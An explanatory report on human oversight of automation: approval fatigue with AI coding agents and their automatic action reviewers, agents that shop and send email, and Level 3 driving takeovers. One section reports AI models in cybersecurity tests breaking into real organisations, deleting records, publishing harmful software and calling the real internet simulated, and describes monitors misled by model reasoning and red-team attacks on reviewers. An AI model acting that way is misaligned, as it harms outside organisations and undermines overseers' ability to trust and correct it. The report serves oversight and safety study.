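Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve because they have to approve so much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 97.1%, for Amazon's coding agent Kiro.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97 of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates are hard to compare.

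People's workarounds are clearer evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions started with every tool trusted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had written a rule to allow any command that begins with "python". A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so this rule lets through almost anything.

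Measuring attention directly requires planting an error and seeing who notices it. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

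Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automatic check that Anthropic built blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed. Requiring both a tester and the check to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so human approval added almost nothing, at least with these testers.

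Programmers working on their own projects might do better, since the testers had no code or customers to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that did best in the comparison. Still, six in seven testers approved clearly dangerous commands, so a company should not assume that its own staff read the prompts unless it has tested whether they do.

### Replacing the prompt with an automatic check

Anthropic calls its alternative auto mode, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review and undo later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second AI model that stands in for the human approver.

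That model works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model looks again and reasons through the case. It sees what the user asked for and the actions the agent has proposed, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
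|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed it | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed it | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real sessions, but the sample is only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

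In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes, and the agent decides to overwrite the project's shared history. The model may treat the request as permission to overwrite, which the user never mentioned. A user at the keyboard would at least know whether they had meant to allow it.

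When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user, who then becomes the fallback person. If the agent has no screen on which to ask, the software ends the session, much as an automated car stops when nobody can take over.

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October the company announced the same change for most other Claude apps.

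By then, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had built attacks designed to get past the check, and Anthropic had used some of them to strengthen it. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. Users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may work on different projects. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

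Despite these results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment if reviewing means studying a few important actions instead of clicking through hundreds. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who already reads every action carefully.

### How many prompts remain

OpenAI and Amazon have made similar changes. Codex's version, Auto-review, keeps the sandbox and replaces the person at its boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, explains that the agent has the same limits as before and only the reviewer is different. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

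- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713.
- Of the 7 it refused, the agent found a safer alternative for 4 and asked the user about 3.

With manual approval, the user would have had to read all 720 requests, which would take four hours at 20 seconds each. A user who gets only three requests can spend five minutes on each and finish in 15 minutes. Fewer requests can therefore mean better human review, provided the right ones reach the user.

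In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, and that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmless-looking request, or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

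Amazon's version, announced in November 2026, is off by default. In a week of internal use, about 30% of actions went to the automatic reviewer, which passed about 2% of those to the user, or roughly 6 in every 1,000 actions overall. Before the change, Kiro had asked users about 158 in every 1,000, though the two samples came from different weeks and products.

### Agents that shop and send email

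People who don't write software face the same choice with personal agents. OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are always-on assistants that have their own computers and work through the apps a user connects. Users decide what a dot may do by itself, partly through "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users can also pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Users are overseers for most of the dot's work and gates for particular steps. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that the price of a recently bought television has dropped, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

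OpenAI began with stricter rules. Its *Operator System Card*, written for an earlier agent that used websites, describes a policy of human oversight and explicit confirmation for actions such as making payments, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now describes an "Always allow" setting, which lets supported actions in some personal accounts go ahead without repeated prompts. Riskier actions may still need confirmation, or the software may refuse them.

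Payments still need the user's approval. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for dots and other agents, requires "a security check for every purchase". The user reviews the goods, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The scan confirms who approved the purchase but doesn't show whether they read the details.

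Approval fatigue should be less of a problem with shopping than with coding. Most people make only a few purchases a day, and they can judge a pair of shoes and a price more easily than a line of shell code. But OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy things without asking, within limits on spending, categories or periods of time. A monthly limit of $200 would cap the loss from a bad purchase but wouldn't prevent the purchase.

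The French company Mistral has kept a stricter approval rule. According to its *Safety and approvals*, its agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This protects someone who sends two important emails a day, but someone who sends forty routine ones may soon approve them as automatically as programmers approve commands.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

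Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they see as a more basic problem than the number of prompts. Their thesis extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use AI agents.

The argument starts with workload, since users have their own task to finish while they supervise the agent. To judge an action, they need to know the agent's plan, what it has done and what might go wrong. The agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it, so people rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

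People who rely on shortcuts gradually lose practice at the reasoning that oversight requires, as Bainbridge's operators lost practice at running a plant. The effect could be large, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs make later oversight harder, even if no developer intended it.

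The evidence is strongest on attention. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate fell by more than two-thirds as prompts accumulated, which supports the argument even though the company used the experiment to justify asking people less often. But this decline happened within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, for example, but brain activity during essay writing is a poor measure of whether a programmer can spot a dangerous command. Their paper relies on earlier research rather than a new experiment, and presents the training loop only as a possibility.

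The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often partway through a long plan. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that safety rules require oversight now.

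Their remedies include having users record their own view before they see the agent's, letting them review related changes together, and requiring them to regularly do some of the work without AI. They also want companies to make sure that the person who approves an output isn't the one who benefits from it. Some of their proposals resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI have built, such as limits on what an agent may do alone and automatic checks before human review. The two sides largely agree that approving every small action works badly, but they disagree about whether people who no longer have to approve everything will still be able to step in.

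### Interruptions as evidence

Anthropic is more hopeful, arguing in its February study that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. It interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively watching. It recommends against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because these would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The later experiment with testers supports that recommendation, but it didn't measure how well people perform as overseers, because it tested them only as gates.

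The interruption figures can also be read in other ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the same users as intervening not much more often than newcomers. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%.

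Even if every interruption is useful, the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes people miss. Suppose new users give the agent easy tasks, and it makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 turns. If they interrupt 5 of those 10 turns, they catch half the mistakes. Experienced users give it harder tasks, and it makes a serious mistake in 30 of every 100 turns. If they interrupt 9 of those 30, they catch fewer than a third of the mistakes, so their oversight is worse even though they interrupt nearly twice as often.

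To decide between the two views, researchers would need to know what people failed to catch:

| Measurement | If agents wear down oversight | If users learn to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that the same people catch over a year | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Share of serious real errors that users stop before they cause damage | Falls with heavy use | Stays level or rises |
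| Ability to find faults in code without an agent's help | Falls among heavy users | Stays level |

The planted errors should appear during automatic approval on people's own projects and be equally hard to spot throughout the year. Researchers would also need to randomly assign people to approve each action, to watch an agent that runs by default, or to alternate between working with and without one. Otherwise they could not separate the effect of the agent from the habits of people who choose to use it heavily. A company introducing a new default could do this by giving it to a random half of its users some months before the rest.

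It could also record how long people spend on the few decisions they are still asked to make, and whether they take longer over more complex actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such measurements but warn that they amount to workplace surveillance, since an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance. People who know that longer reviews are rated better may also leave the prompt open while they do something else.

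## When a test of an AI model reaches real systems

A programmer who stops approving an agent's actions one by one can still watch the screen and interrupt the agent. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies learned that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests, in some cases while nobody was watching.

The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems so that its developer can choose safeguards before release. In a typical exercise, called "capture the flag", the model must break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of text. Developers run these tests without the safeguards that normally block such work, so the tests are safe only if the model can reach nothing but the practice machines. Irregular, an outside testing company, built exercises for Anthropic, Meta and Google, and a configuration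 error left some of the exercises connected to the internet.

### Who was watching

The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026. It covers four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models, across seven runs that each had roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models alternated between reasoning and acting, with no messages from a person in between. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but did not list the systems they were allowed to attack.

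| Model | Effect on real organisations | What the model did | When staff found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, one run | It broke into outside systems | Tried eight times to abort the task, but carried on | August |
| Opus 4.7, four runs | It downloaded one company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, and carried on | 24 July |
| Mythos 5, one run | 15 systems installed harmful software it had published, and it entered a security company's database | Described the internet as simulated, and carried on | 24 July |
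| Internal research model, one run | It broke into an unrelated company's system | Stopped by itself | 24 July |

The Opus 4.6 run in January most clearly lacked a fallback person. When the model found that its target was offline, it first tried to abort. A person who received that request could have ended the run, but nobody was there, and the model went on to break into other organisations' systems.

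The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the same model backed away only about 5% of the time. The only outside intervention came from the public repository where Mythos 5 had published its software. The repository's automatic security system removed the software within an hour, but the 15 systems had already installed it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that staff monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Staff could stop a run, but nothing alerted them that one needed stopping until 23 July, when they began to look for problems and halted every cybersecurity evaluation.

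### How the incidents came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Staff found three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days later. The two organisations they could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest of these incidents had happened in April, about three months before.

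That search missed some transcripts. Staff found the January incident in August, about seven months later, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that has since agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude.

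Google also found out late that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened in May and that Irregular says it told the affected AI companies in late July. Google did not think it had to tell the public and confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Sabin writes that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real, but by then it had already gained access. Google explained that the model had treated the three websites as part of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

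Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. In its statement, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular but does not say whether anyone at either company was watching the test.

Responsibility for checks was less clear because two companies shared the test. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic also blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Companies that agree to isolate a test still need to decide who will check the isolation and who will watch the run.

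### When reading the results afterwards is enough

Anthropic had planned for a test, in which people read the results after the run ends. This is reasonable if the test can't affect real systems. In a silent trial of a medical AI, for example, researchers can discover a serious error months later without patients having been harmed.

The internet connection removed that protection. The models' actions affected organisations that had never agreed to take part, much as Uber's test cars exposed other people on the road to risk. Uber had an operator who could brake, whereas Anthropic's reviewers could only provide asynchronous correction, which came too late to save the records that Opus 4.7 deleted. Saving them would have required a person or an automatic system able to intervene during the run.

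Nobody chose to turn these tests into live operation, so nobody changed the staffing to match. A team can avoid this mismatch by planning supervision around what the model could do if the isolation failed. A model that has instructions to attack computers and lacks its usual safeguards could do a great deal of damage through an open connection, while one that answers exam questions could do little.

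What a model writes about its own actions can also mislead reviewers. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own account.

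An automated monitor made a similar mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% once the model's reasoning was removed. This supports the design of Claude Code's auto mode, which hides the agent's explanations from the model that checks its actions. Human reviewers may also do better if they look at the actions before the explanations.

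### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before restarting its own evaluations, it added an automatic check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The run therefore ends without waiting for anyone to respond. The automatic shutdown that Bainbridge recommended suits a software test, because stopping a test by mistake only wastes some computing time, whereas stopping a car on a motorway can cause a crash. The person who receives the alert can then investigate without rushing to stop the model.

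Anthropic also asked outside testers to adopt several practices:

- Before each evaluation, they verify that the environment is isolated.
- They confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.
- They tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction, while "You do not have internet access" is a claim that may turn out to be false.
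- During the run, an automatic monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Before an evaluation, testers should also have the model try to escape from the environment, so that they can fix any weakness it finds. Anthropic asks for close human supervision during this attempt. The testers know when the dangerous behaviour may occur, so the supervisor has a specific event to watch for.

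Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the recorded incidents. But the company built them after those incidents, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different failure. For a harder test, the company could open unauthorised connections to a dummy network in some practice runs, without telling the staff on duty. It could then measure how long the run takes to end and how long a person takes to respond.

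### Pauses, halt orders and reviews

An unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI later changed how it trains and tests models. In August, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It also tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems.

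Besides pausing, a developer could train its models without live internet access, set up a central way to halt a running model, and require a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

These measures give people different roles, which become clear from what happens if the person does nothing:

| Measure | Human role | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
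| Pause | Gate, because somebody must decide to restart | Work stays stopped |
| Training without live internet access | Setting a limit in advance, with no role during the run | The limit stays in place |
| Halt order | Overseer | The model keeps running |
| Review between stages | Gate | The model stays at its current stage |

In one of Anthropic's runs, the model took more than 1,800 actions. Even if the run lasted 34 hours, the model acted at least once every 68 seconds on average. At that pace, a model that stops within 30 seconds of a halt order would usually take no more than one further action.

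Noticing the problem can take far longer. If staff check each run once an hour, a harmful action goes unseen for 30 minutes on average, and the 30 seconds add only about 2% to the response time. At Anthropic, noticing took months. A halt order also can't recover data the model has already copied or remove software that other people have installed.

Reviews between stages suit human judgement better, because people can examine the evidence before the model moves to the next stage. However, a review before release cannot prevent harm during the tests that supply its evidence, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during such tests. A developer that uses these reviews therefore still needs isolation and live monitoring during research.

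### Should somebody supervise every run?

The best argument for supervising every run is that nobody can tell in advance which will go wrong. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Reviewers who read a random 5% of runs would have had about a 74% chance of missing all six (0.95^6). They could have improved their chances by sampling every exercise, since four of the six runs used the same one, but they would still have read the transcripts too late to prevent the harm.

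Some tests also need internet access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its evaluations. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Testers cannot rely on isolation when a model has such access, so supervision during the run matters more.

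The arguments against having a person watch every run concern volume, speed and cost. If the 141,006 runs had lasted an hour each on average, watching each one separately would have taken about 70 people working full time for a year. A 34-hour run would need 68 shifts to keep each watcher within the half-hour limit from Mackworth's experiments. Most watchers would never see a harmful run, the condition most likely to produce automation complacency. They would also have to judge an action every minute or so, in exercises that testers design to look realistic.

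Better isolation might prevent more harm for less money. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. One person who checks the connection before a batch of runs could protect the whole batch. But a model that finds an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did in July, may still get out.

Automatic monitoring can cover every run without a person watching each one, but it has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones, which requires information about which systems are within scope. The safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents, but they would also have blocked the exercises themselves, because they are triggered by instructions to attack a system.

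People still have to deal with the alerts that automated checks raise. By spring 2026, checks at Anthropic were flagging faulty training environments faster than staff could handle them. According to Anthropic, reviewers dismissed some correct alerts as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

For most runs, the evidence supports using a monitor that stops the run automatically and a person on call who investigates. Continuous human attention is easier to justify for escape tests, the first runs in a new environment and runs with deliberate internet access. The false alarm rate determines how many people the company needs. With 1,000 runs a day and 15 minutes per alert, a rate of 0.5% means 75 minutes of work a day, while 5% means more than 12 hours. At the higher rate, reviewers will have a reason to dismiss alerts without reading them unless the company adds staff.

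## The driver who must take over: conditional automation

In conditional automation, or Level 3, the fallback person in the driver's seat may watch a film but must take over when the car signals them to. When an automatic check stops a test of an AI model, the person on call can investigate without hurrying, but a driver called on to take over on a motorway has only seconds, and the car is still moving. Unlike Uber's operator in Tempe, who had to spot the software's errors herself, a Level 3 driver usually gets a warning. The driver then has to put down whatever they are doing, work out what is happening and drive.

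### From the warning to the stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out this handover step by step. It took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

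The car must keep checking that the driver is able to take over. It needs at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it detects fewer than two, it warns the driver at once and must prompt them to take over within 15 seconds. A driver may therefore look away from the road, but may not sleep or climb into the back seat.

The regulation calls the request to take over a "transition demand". The sequence is:

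1. The car detects a limit. If it knows about the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a fault, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Its built-in screens stop showing films and other entertainment. The car keeps driving, though it may slow down.
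3. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel.
4. The driver takes over by steering, for example. If they only take hold of the wheel, the car must first confirm that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes and stops, either in its own lane or somewhere safer that it can reach.

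After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or faulty brakes, the car may start to stop immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements. The driver has the least time to help in these cases, although that help could matter most.

The car must deal with sudden obstacles itself, by braking as hard as necessary or swerving. Uber's test system, by contrast, held back emergency braking for a second and relied on the operator to act.

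### How far the car travels

At a steady speed of *v* metres per second, a car covers 10*v* metres in ten seconds. It then needs another *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, where *a* is its deceleration. Under the regulation, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
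| Further distance needed to stop | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total if the driver never responds | 201 m | 524 m |
| Minimum distance at which sensors must detect objects ahead | 46 m | 150 m |
| Time to cover that minimum distance | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |

If a car's sensors only just meet the minimum, it cannot give the driver ten seconds' notice of a stationary lorry, but it can still stop in time. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the rate used to set the required detection distances, it stops within 28 metres from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. The ten-second warning is therefore useful mainly for limits that the car can predict from a map or that develop gradually, such as an exit or worsening rain.

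### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Take-over time was the time from the warning, or from the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies gave 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

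Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Long time available instead of short | +1.35 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual warning alone* | −1.41 s |

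\* Based on five or fewer studies.

A slower takeover is not necessarily worse, because drivers with more time may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over. Handheld devices are more worrying, and Zhang and colleagues recommended banning them during automated driving if takeovers can be urgent. The UN regulation requires the car's own screens to stop showing a film, but a phone can keep playing one.

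Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, but the slowest drivers matter most for safety. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average. In one study they cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. With that average and spread, about 1 driver in 1,000 would take more than ten seconds if the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, and about 1 in 80 if they followed a skewed (log-normal) curve. The situation in that study was not urgent, so some drivers may have chosen to take their time. But published averages can also understate takeover times, because they leave out participants who never responded.

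Someone who has just woken up may need longer still. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which the seat reclined to 45 degrees and a voice told participants whether they could sleep. When they had to take over, the car raised the backrest and gave them 30 seconds before it came to a standstill. That is three times the UN minimum of ten seconds, which applies when the car has checked that the driver is awake. A car that lets people sleep would probably have to give much more than ten seconds' warning, or work without a fallback driver.

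Takeover times in simulators may not match those on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in Zhang's analysis. The drivers in the two analyses may have differed in training and in what they were doing before the takeover, so the gap does not show that ordinary Level 3 drivers would be faster on the road.

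### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

Reaction time is a poor measure of how well somebody drives after taking over. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average with a five-second warning and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second one. Gold and colleagues still recommended at least seven seconds of warning, though even with seven, drivers had a poor grasp of the situation around them.

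Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need to respond, but get worse if the warning comes too early. Drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. This general pattern doesn't give a single best time. In the experiments they compared, the recommended warnings left drivers an average of 6 seconds after a typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The total, just under nine seconds, is close to the UN's ten. But the individual recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers used different standards for a good takeover. For example, a driver who brakes hard may keep a safe distance from the car in front but frighten the passengers.

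Some experiments measure only the driver's first response. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* timed drivers until they pressed a "takeover" button, which shows that they noticed the warning but not that they could handle the car. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) takes a better approach by separately measuring reaction time, the driver's own opinion of the takeover, and the objective quality of the driving. Its simulator experiment combined three levels of traffic with three secondary tasks, so researchers could see whether a task harmed driving even if it did not slow the first response.

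The evidence is weakest on the effect of how long drivers have been out of the loop. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did memory tasks while the car drove, and the warning came after 30 to 60 seconds. A real driver might have been watching a film for 40 minutes. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse the length of the automated drive because many studies did not report it.

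Participants in that experiment also took over repeatedly in different traffic, with breaks in between. People are about a second faster the second time they take over, so such experiments may underestimate how long a driver needs for the first takeover in months, after the loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about.

Road tests have their own bias. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in real cars with only partial automation, driven by young, experienced and highly attentive people. The researchers advise treating the measured times as relatively short reference values. A better test of Level 3 would put ordinary owners on a closed track, let the car drive for different lengths of time, and measure their steering and braking after a single unexpected request to take over.

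### What happened to Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system available to US drivers. It arrived there in late 2023 on the EQS and S-Class (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). It worked in motorway traffic jams at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) (Slashdot, *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*). In Germany, Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h, at which a car covers 264 metres in ten seconds.

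Particle.news' *Mercedes-Benz Pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot, Refocuses on City-Capable Level 2 Assist* reports that, besides the speed limit, the system required daylight, clear weather, readable lane markings, often a vehicle ahead to follow, and a mapped motorway in places such as Germany, California and Nevada. A commuter who paid for the system could therefore be unable to use it in a traffic jam on a dark winter evening. A June 2025 software update made it available in more situations, including some construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025).

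In January 2026, Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the revised S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. But the company told WardsAuto that it was working on a future Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and it has begun road trials of a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

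Other European carmakers have also pulled back from Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, from the revised 7 Series. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November that BMW is continuing development. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its AutoDrive system was ready to deploy, then shelved it before any customer could buy it.

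*三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that Level 3 struggles commercially because it is expensive, works in few places and gets little use. The manufacturer also takes on part of the responsibility for driving, so it must spend more on testing rare situations and faces greater legal risk. Supervised systems work in more places and leave responsibility with the driver.

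### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

*Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, suggests that the retreat from Level 3 may be progress, even though it is a step backwards. It describes driver assistants taking on more tasks while robotaxis advance. Private cars would stay at Level 2 for now, and Level 4 would arrive by another route. The safety argument for skipping Level 3 is that it encourages drivers to stop paying attention, then requires them to take over at short notice, when they may be out of practice.

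But Level 2 also depends on people. Mercedes now promotes MB.Drive Assist Pro, a "Level 2++" system that lets drivers nudge the car through difficult situations (King, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*). The driver must supervise it throughout and cannot count on ten seconds' warning of a mistake. If the system drives well for months, its owner will be tempted to stop watching, as Uber's operator was.

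Zhang and colleagues' statistical model estimates that, other conditions being equal, drivers take over in an average of 1.62 seconds with partial automation (Level 2) and 2.15 seconds at higher levels. But this half-second advantage helps only a driver who notices the problem. Concern about human attention is therefore a better argument for going straight to Level 4 than for staying at Level 2.

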